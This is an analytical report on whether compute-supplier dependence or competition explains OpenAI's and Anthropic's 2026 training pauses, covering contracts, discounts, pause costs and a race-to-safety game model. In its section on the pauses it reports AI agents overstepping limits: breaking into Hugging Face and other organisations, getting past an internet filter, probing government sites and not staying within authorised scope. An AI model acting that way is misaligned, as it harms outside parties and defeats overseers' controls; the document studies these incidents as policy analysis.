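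The CMA reached its conclusions about Anthropic when the deals were much smaller. At the time, Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, compared with a minimum of $121.3 billion now. But Anthropic also buys from more suppliers than it did in 2024, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. The CMA could reach a different conclusion about Google in a new review, but the larger contract alone would not determine the outcome.

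Regulators' attention may have kept suppliers from seeking more formal rights, because demanding a veto over training decisions would give regulators strong evidence that a supplier controls the lab. Microsoft gave up its observer seat while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI, and the FTC staff also list inquiries by the European Commission and the French competition authority.

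### Power over capacity and prices

A supplier has the most power over compute it hasn't sold yet. If Google withheld capacity it had already promised, it would risk a serious breach of contract, and Anthropic could then cancel. But suppliers have not promised a fixed amount of the extra chips Anthropic expects to buy for 2028–2031. A supplier that disliked a pause could offer less of this capacity, deliver it later or charge more.

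SpaceX can act more directly, because its 90-day notice clause will let it end its contract without showing that Anthropic did anything wrong. SpaceX therefore has the clearest contractual power over Anthropic of any supplier, though it isn't known to own a stake in the company.

Discounts give suppliers another way to apply pressure. FTC staff reported that some of the discounts cloud companies gave their partner labs were much larger than certain advertised ones, but they could not compare them with those that other big customers negotiated privately. Google advertised about 56 per cent off some AI machines for customers who committed to three years.

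A supplier can raise a lab's costs substantially by making a small cut to a large discount. If the discount falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the lab pays 60 cents instead of 50 for each dollar of list price, an increase of a fifth. On purchases of $16.5 billion a year, the average implied by Anthropic's minimum with Google, that would add $3.3 billion. Existing contracts may fix the price, so the threat of a smaller discount would mostly apply to new ones.

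Owning shares in the lab restrains the supplier only slightly. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra dollar, Amazon would gain the dollar and lose roughly 15 cents through the lower value of its 14.7 per cent stake. It would still be about 85 cents better off, unless the higher price drove Anthropic to a competitor.

Switching suppliers is slow, however. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its published code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Software for one kind of chip often does not run on another. The tools for programming Amazon's Trainium chips work only with Amazon's chips, and Nvidia's CUDA works only with Nvidia's. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it could probably move faster than OpenAI did if another supplier had capacity to sell.

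Chips were scarce in 2024, and one cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its supply. When other customers are waiting, a supplier loses little by turning a lab away, which makes a threat to do so more believable.

Suppliers can hold a lab back without intending to apply pressure. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was too slow to provide servers, according to press reports that FTC staff cite. A lab in that position might hesitate to annoy a supplier it needed in order to expand. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the supplier had asked for anything.

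Nvidia tried to gain this kind of influence over cloud companies in 2026. In July it introduced a programme in which it promises to rent part of a new data centre, or to cover the shortfall if the owner's revenue falls below an agreed minimum. In return it receives a share of revenue above that minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports that these promises totalled $36 billion by late July and typically last six years.

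According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia told some cloud companies in the programme that they could rent its chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred to spread capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of it. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia then reportedly put some deals on hold, partly because of internal worries about competition law. Nvidia replied that the programme was "still in place" and evolving, which does not address whether it had demanded to approve customers.

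If the report is right, a supplier that provides money as well as chips may try to decide who gets computing power. The report also says that the customers resisted and Nvidia feared regulators, which suggests two limits on such attempts. Nvidia apparently wanted to spread its chips among more customers, and the reports do not connect the demand with safety or with any lab's plans to pause.

### Power over sales

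Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google. In these sales, a business buys access to Claude through its existing cloud account. The cloud company bills it, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The fees came to about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales.

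Cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026 with Microsoft included, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of this increase had gone to the three cloud companies, they would have kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales they handled. Their cut was probably lower because the partners include other companies, but it may still have risen since 2025.

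These sales make a long pause riskier for Anthropic even if no supplier objects to it. As Claude aged, a cloud company could display a newer model more prominently, lower its price or have sales staff recommend it. If cloud sales still made up 48 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, losing a tenth of them would have cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion that quarter. The cloud company could do this without breaking a contract or making a threat, since companies routinely promote better products.

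Anthropic warns in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could create "conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard. The cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which would help them compete against it. But Anthropic also presents the arrangement as an advantage, because the cloud companies' sales networks reach customers it would struggle to reach alone.

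The cloud companies have reasons not to make Claude less prominent, since they earn fees on it, own part of Anthropic, and compete with one another to sell it. If Amazon made Claude hard to find on Bedrock, a determined customer could still get it from Google, Microsoft, or Anthropic itself. Anthropic is more likely to lose customers who do not care much which model they use and take whatever their cloud provider suggests.

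### Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but reportedly learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

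Three days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. By 22 November, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

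Microsoft had no vote on reinstating Sam Altman, but it could make refusing much worse for the board. Employees who leave a lab usually lose access to its models and computers, but OpenAI staff who moved to Microsoft would have had both. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on, adding "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything", which FTC staff quote. By refusing, the board risked being left in control of a company with almost no staff while its former employees continued the same work at Microsoft.

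Microsoft also controlled money that OpenAI was counting on. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of it took the form of computing.

Microsoft's offer alone probably did not bring Altman back. Many employees were loyal to him, and the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have made some of them rich. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides and signed the letter. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the directors misjudged both their staff and Microsoft.

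The dispute was not about a pause; the board had not ordered OpenAI to stop training or hold back a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the background, at least for her.

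A real pause might set off a similar chain of events if leadership imposed it on unwilling staff. Researchers who wanted to continue could leave for a supplier with spare chips, taking their knowledge of how to build the paused model with them. If most staff agreed with the pause, the supplier would have few people to hire, and this pressure would be much weaker.

How well the supplier could carry on without the lab would also depend on its rights to the lab's technology. Microsoft had a broad licence from OpenAI. Staff found that partners had access to some core technology in multiple partnerships, so at least one of Anthropic's two early partners had such access too. It is unclear from the published study whether that access would let the partner continue without Anthropic.

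### Has a supplier pressed a lab not to pause?

It is not known whether investor-suppliers have pressed labs to keep training. The FTC staff's account of the three partnerships describes no such pressure, but the agency did not ask about pauses in its orders. The companies also stopped sending material in September 2024, well before the pauses of 2026, and staff blacked out many passages. Executives could apply pressure in private conversations, which might leave no trace in a contract or a prospectus.

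Anthropic's warnings about conflicts of interest do not establish how much power its investor-suppliers have over its decisions either. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, and some of those risks may never occur.

In one earlier case, a supplier tested a model without waiting for a safety review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some had.

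That case concerned early public use of a model, not its training. Microsoft used its own access to the model, and the case does not show it pressing OpenAI to do anything. Delaying a release for safety reasons may protect the public only if every supplier with its own access to the model also holds back.

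## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training more than once and each held back a finished model, while bound by contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The training pauses lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, and the labs kept selling their existing models. A lab with very large commitments can therefore pause part of its training for a short time. Neither lab stopped all its training for a long period, and outsiders have not verified when the pauses began and ended.

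The labs have described the costs of these pauses in words and not in dollars:

| Date and lab | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June, Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Sales of other Claude models | About four months | Model too dangerous for the public | Much of a lead of several months |
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Sales of existing models | Two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Resources moved to safety |
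| August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Sales of existing models | Until 28 August | The same attack | None known |
| Summer, Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | None known |
| 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Sales of existing models | 11 days | A model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet | A competitive cost |
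| October, OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No end date | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None known |
| November to January, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and new releases | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment | A "very substantial" delay in a close race |
| By 30 November, Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Sales of existing models | Until safeguards improve | Risk of misuse | "Costly delays" |

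### OpenAI's August pauses

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

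OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Outsiders don't know whether Astra would have come out sooner without the pauses. They can't have delayed it by more than six or seven weeks, because OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack only on 20 July.

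The attack also took up engineering time. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. An estimate based on idle chips would leave out this engineering time.

By September OpenAI was short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its capacity. OpenAI could therefore have used at least some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve the customers it was turning away. Siddiqui also reported that Altman had recently told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.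 Later that month OpenAI halted training again because of another incident, without such an agreement.

### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

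The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said on 30 November that the pause followed an internal model's unauthorised access to the internet, which supports the first explanation. The earlier incidents may still have made OpenAI more ready to stop.

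This was the broadest halt of the year because it covered testing and some internal use as well as training. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. If the wider halt began only when OpenAI announced it, around 25 September, most of the affected work stopped for about a week.

At $45 billion a year for servers, and assuming 40 per cent of them are used for training, as we did earlier for Anthropic, 11 days of idle training chips would cost OpenAI about $0.5 billion. OpenAI may have put some of the chips to other use, which would lower the cost.

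During the halt, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Moveable Feed's newsletter post *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) says that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, though it relies on other outlets' reporting.

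By the end of November OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2, so customers waited perhaps two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have used some of its work on the shelved GPT-6.1 in GPT-6.2. If so, it lost less than the full cost of training GPT-6.1.

OpenAI has also added a step that could delay future training. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that before any reinforcement learning run that OpenAI expects to make a model much more capable, the company now writes a "safety case", an argument that the run is safe enough to proceed. Altman said that earlier safety policies focused on releasing finished models. A safety case can help OpenAI find a problem before the run starts, when the chips are easier to reassign.

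### Anthropic's delays before the autumn

Anthropic's four-month delay to Mythos was the longest in the table, but it delayed the public release, not training. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. A lab that holds back a model for safety can lose revenue and still fail to contain the model if its security is weak.

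In the summer Anthropic paused a much narrower activity. It stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. It also halted cyber evaluations with outside parties, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

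A lab can pause this way with little disruption because the model can keep training on other tasks. The chips stay in use, though the model may learn less about the subjects in the paused environments. Anthropic said this pause lasted several weeks, but outsiders can't work out how much it slowed the company without knowing how many environments were paused or what share of its training they made up.

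### The pretraining delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay did not follow an incident and that Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". An Associated Press report carried by the American television station WPXI adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

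Amodei described how Anthropic was using the time. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, as Mathur reports. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing some outside software with its own and improving its pretraining data. Some of this could have happened without a delay, but moving staff away from training makes it more likely that the company did slow down.

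Anthropic continued to release models despite the delay. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Any gap in its releases would appear only in 2027.

Anthropic did not release some other models to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches says more narrowly that Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The narrower description fits better with the releases of 9 November.

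Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, Anthropic can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. It can also continue capability research with other models, so most of its compute should stay in use.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these two measures would slow AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. According to the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

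The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If researchers find better training methods in those six weeks, the next pretraining run will start later but produce a better model than it would have in November. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland projects that repeating the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

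Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a lab in such a close race. His view and Lifland's may both be right, since Amodei was comparing release dates and Lifland was estimating when AI will reach certain abilities. If Lifland's estimate is roughly correct, Anthropic will make up most of the lost time, so the delay is also a smaller commercial sacrifice than losing a full six weeks.

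### What outsiders could check

The public evidence for the pretraining delay comes from Anthropic. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

The best evidence is in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move a date. The prospectus does not establish that the new date was later than the one Anthropic would have chosen for ordinary business reasons.

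A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend its compute on later stages of their training anyway. In that case, the delay would involve little sacrifice and change little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had described it so publicly. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but employees might disagree about whether a run would have started in November.

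Cloud suppliers may not be able to confirm a pause in pretraining either. They could see whether Anthropic's servers were busy, but the servers would also be busy if Anthropic used them for research or for customers. To confirm a pause, someone would need to know what the machines were doing and what the company had planned for them.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, had some of this access. Its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the speedup probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

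METR's visit ended before the weeks in which pretraining was on hold, so its estimate doesn't cover that delay. The estimate does cover the period around Anthropic's summer pause in training environments, and it suggests that the company was still moving quickly. But the comparison is with the previous year, so Anthropic might have moved even faster without the pause.

Both labs have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi doubts they have fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect technical secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For the 14-day wait, Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

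OpenAI's pauses are no better documented. Their dates come from the company's own posts and press reports. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not study the company's training schedule.

### What the labs said about the cost

The two labs say that pausing hurts their revenue and their position against rivals. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, or has no real choice.

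OpenAI's account is similar. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The company said its September halt set it back against competitors, and called for common standards so that labs that take more time over safety do not fall behind. Altman had written in September that slowing down "will be well worth this cost". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace.

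These statements fit the earlier calculation, in which lost earnings matter more to the decision than payments for unused chips, but they are weak evidence of the size of the loss. A lab that tells the public it gave up a lead looks responsible and technically ahead, so it has a reason to emphasize the sacrifice. Anthropic had another reason in its prospectus, where it needed to warn investors of anything that might reduce its revenue.

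OpenAI's sales are more independent evidence. Its revenue fell short of its fourth-quarter target, and the lukewarm response to GPT-6.2 may not be the only reason. OpenAI began the quarter without GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell from October. If the target assumed those sales, shelving the model could explain part of the shortfall. The September halt may also have contributed, for example by leaving less time to improve GPT-6.2, but no public figures separate these causes.

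OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their training in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and most of its advanced work for up to 11 days in September. Anthropic then delayed pretraining for at least six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post judged that OpenAI had slowed by about as much as Anthropic that autumn. If so, each lab lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone, although they had not coordinated the dates. Google and the Chinese labs could still have gained on both.

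The pauses were also much shorter than the slowdown Amodei has said would help most. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his September argument that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if labs used the time to improve alignment. Six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. The article also notes that by "pacing" Amodei did not mean halting training, and Altman made the same distinction.

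A year's delay could therefore consist of many small delays or slower progress in every run. The labs' experience in 2026 gives some idea of the cost of one small delay, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a long series of them. For example, customers who tolerate one late model may leave after the third.

### How investors reacted

Shares in AI infrastructure companies fell after Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. Investors had some reason to worry, because labs might order fewer chips and data centres if every lab slowed down for a year or more. But A Moveable Feed notes that technology shares were also falling more widely later that month, so the essay may explain only part of the decline.

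Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay. According to WPXI, they gained $14.57 to close at $106.45, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's market value.

Most of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares that day, not from the delay. MSCI's change took effect at the close of trading. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, so more than half of the day's gain came later, as the close approached. Some of the morning's buyers may also have been trying to buy before the index funds did.

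Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October, so investors who read the prospectus already knew it would last more than a month. On 30 November they learned the dates and that it would last at least six weeks.

Even without these complications, the cost of a short delay would be hard to see in the share price. In the earlier calculation, a six-week pause would reduce revenue by about $8 billion at worst, or about 60 cents per Anthropic share, whereas the price moved by almost $15 in a day. The shares had been volatile since the listing, with the company's value reaching $2 trillion on its first day of trading before settling at around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports.

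The listing is a slightly better test. Investors bought a record amount of stock after the prospectus disclosed the delay, and they paid more per share than Anthropic had assumed when it estimated its proceeds. The delay did not deter many of them. But they were buying the whole company, including its fast-growing sales and its plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. They might have reacted very differently to a plan to stop training for a year.

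### How suppliers reacted

After Amodei's September essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing" to improve alignment, according to The Free Press Journal. This is direct evidence that a major investor and cloud supplier did not oppose the idea of slowing down. However, Nadella was commenting on a general proposal, not a particular halt that would affect Microsoft's revenue.

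Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, posted "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported. Musk's business also builds rival models, so a slowdown at Anthropic could help him as well as hurt him.

Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not require Google or Nvidia to accept a pause by their customers.

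Suppliers' purchases and contracts are more informative than these statements. The October prospectus disclosed the pretraining delay, and the following month seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, still agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. All seven could have read about the delay before they paid. Amazon and Oracle did not take part, so their views can't be inferred from the purchase.

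Anthropic also kept buying more compute. Its minimum commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion between the October prospectus and the amendment of 2 November, as the pretraining delay was beginning. On 26 October, the day Anthropic made the delay public, Broadcom and a group of banks announced the $63 billion deal to finance more chips for Anthropic. A six-week delay to one training run would not change the rent due under that deal.

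## Does dependence on suppliers explain the decisions better than competition does?

Competition explains the labs' decisions in 2026 better than dependence on suppliers does, although the evidence is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic rely most on outside suppliers, yet they publicly slowed their training for safety while companies with their own data centres did not. Both also want their rivals to slow down with them, which would not reduce what they owe suppliers. Compute bills probably matter more in a long pause than in a short one, because a lab could run out of money to pay them.

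### What each explanation predicts

If dependence discourages pauses, then, other things being equal, labs that owe more to the cloud suppliers that invest in them should pause training less often, for less time, or only when they can use the idle chips for something else. The hypothesis is wrong if labs with large commitments to these suppliers pause as readily as labs that own their machines, even when the committed labs have no other use for the chips.

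If competition is what discourages pauses, a lab should be reluctant to pause alone but more willing if its rivals pause too. The lab owes its suppliers the same amount in both cases, so its attitude to a joint pause helps to distinguish the two explanations.

### Five companies compared

A 2026 tracker of AI slowdowns found publicly described safety slowdowns of frontier training at only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

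| Company | Who owns most of its machines | Public safety slowdown of training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its suppliers | August and September |
| Anthropic | Its suppliers and leasing companies | Summer, and November to January |
| Google | Google | None |
| Meta | Meta, which also rents from CoreWeave and Nebius | None |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company | None |

The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Meta did delay a product, Muse, which Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes as a personal AI agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September that the company had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", in a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces. Meta could have kept training models throughout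 the delay, so the case does not contradict the tracker.

A pause costs money even for a company that owns its data centres. If Meta pays $30,000 for a chip and expects to use it for five years, each idle month wastes $500, much as a renter would waste a month's rent. The main difference is that owners have more choice about what else to do with the chip. Zuckerberg says that Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people, so a halt to training might idle a smaller part of its capacity than a similar halt at Anthropic. The hypothesis therefore predicts only a modest difference between owners and renters, which would be hard to detect in five companies.

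Chance alone could produce the pattern in the table. If two of the five companies paused and all were equally likely to, there would be a one in ten chance that they were OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that rent most of their machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other things in common that could explain the pattern.

One difference is the two labs' competitive position. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that they dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Losing a few weeks does less harm to a leader than to a company that is already behind. Google, Meta and xAI may have kept training because they were trying to catch up, regardless of who owned their machines.

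The two labs also have more reason to publicise a pause. Both describe safety as part of their mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Anthropic's prospectus also had to disclose anything that might matter to investors. Google could move the start of a training run by six weeks without telling anyone outside the company.

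Safety incidents explain only some of the difference. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its agents, but Anthropic says its pretraining delay did not follow an incident. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a BBC report from August in which Meta said its AI had hacked another company, yet the tracker lists no training slowdown at Meta. The incidents may have differed in severity, however.

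Not every interruption at the two labs was voluntary. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Counting this shutdown as a safety pause would make Anthropic look more willing to stop than it was.

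Comparing one lab with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it then paused part of its training twice. The larger commitments did not prevent the pauses, but they might have shortened them. Anthropic also had more reason to pause, because its models became more dangerous over the same period.

These comparisons are still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis. The pauses were short or partial, and both labs could use much of the freed capacity for customers or research, as one would expect of labs with large fixed bills. But labs that fear their rivals might be expected to do the same, because a short or partial pause gives up little of a lead. To separate the two explanations, it would help to see whether a lab paused when compute was plentiful and it had no other use for the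 chips, but no such case arose in 2026.

### Would the labs wait longer if their rivals had to?

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. For a law that applied to every lab, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic's contracts would be the same during the longer wait, but its rivals would have to wait too. The difference is only moderate evidence that rivals limit how long Anthropic will wait alone, because it is easier to propose a long wait than to carry one out.

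Anthropic had earlier taken a similar position, pledging in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. A report summarised by Fudan University explains that labs make pauses conditional because a lab that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially while the others continue the dangerous work.

OpenAI also says its uncertainty about rivals makes safety decisions harder. In November it wrote that it was increasingly making these decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Siddiqui noted that rivals might struggle to agree on the joint pause Altman had suggested.

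In public, then, both labs ask for restraint from competitors and not for relief from suppliers. This deserves less weight because a lab can criticise "the race" without offending anyone specific. If it said that Google's or Microsoft's contracts kept it from pausing, it would annoy a company it needs for next year's chips and worry lenders. Private emails and board papers would be better evidence, but outsiders have very few of them.

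### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, and doing more makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. The first team to finish wins, and if its AI is unsafe, everyone suffers.

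Suppose two labs can each do up to ten months of safety work, and each month adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the lab's AI is safe. A lab gets $100 billion if it wins safely, $20 billion if the other lab wins safely, and nothing if there is a disaster. Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B and wins if they finish together.

If A does five months of safety work, its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. B would receive $20 billion if A won with a safe AI, so B can expect $10 billion from letting A win. To overtake A, B would have to do less than one month of safety work, which would give it less than a 10 per cent chance of receiving $100 billion. B can therefore expect less from overtaking A than from letting A win.

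If A did six months, B could do almost two months and still finish first. B would then overtake A, because it could expect nearly $20 billion from doing so, compared with $12 billion from letting A win. A therefore stops at five months, although this leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

When the labs know each other's positions, the leader's choice follows a simple rule, up to the maximum of ten months:

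months of safety work = lead in months ÷ share of the prize lost by coming second

Here the share lost is 80 per cent, so A does 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 months. If second place were worth $50 billion, A could do eight months and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent. If second place were still worth $20 billion but A were only one month ahead, A would do about five weeks and the chance of disaster would be almost 88 per cent.

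The rule helps explain why the leading labs might be the ones to pause, since the leader has time to spare. But it also predicts that two labs in a close race will do little safety work, and OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes the race to self-improving AI as mainly a contest between them and considers 14 days an almost absurdly small concession given the danger.

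In the original paper, the danger usually increases when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when more is known about their capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety work it must skip to win. This is a possible drawback of OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI hopes the figures will help labs agree on common limits. If they do, the benefit could outweigh the risk, but publishing the figures without an agreement might just make the race closer.

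### Adding a fixed compute bill

Now suppose each lab also owes $30 billion for compute, whatever happens. If both have at least $30 billion in reserve, every outcome is worth $30 billion less to them, but winning is still worth $80 billion more than coming second. The bill therefore doesn't change what either lab does, and A still does five months of safety work.

The bill does change their choices if they have no reserves and their owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Winning is then worth $70 billion, and coming second is worth nothing because the $20 billion would not cover the bill and the lab would go bankrupt. B no longer gains anything by letting A win safely, so it would skip all its safety work for even a small chance of finishing first. A can now do only four months of safety work, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

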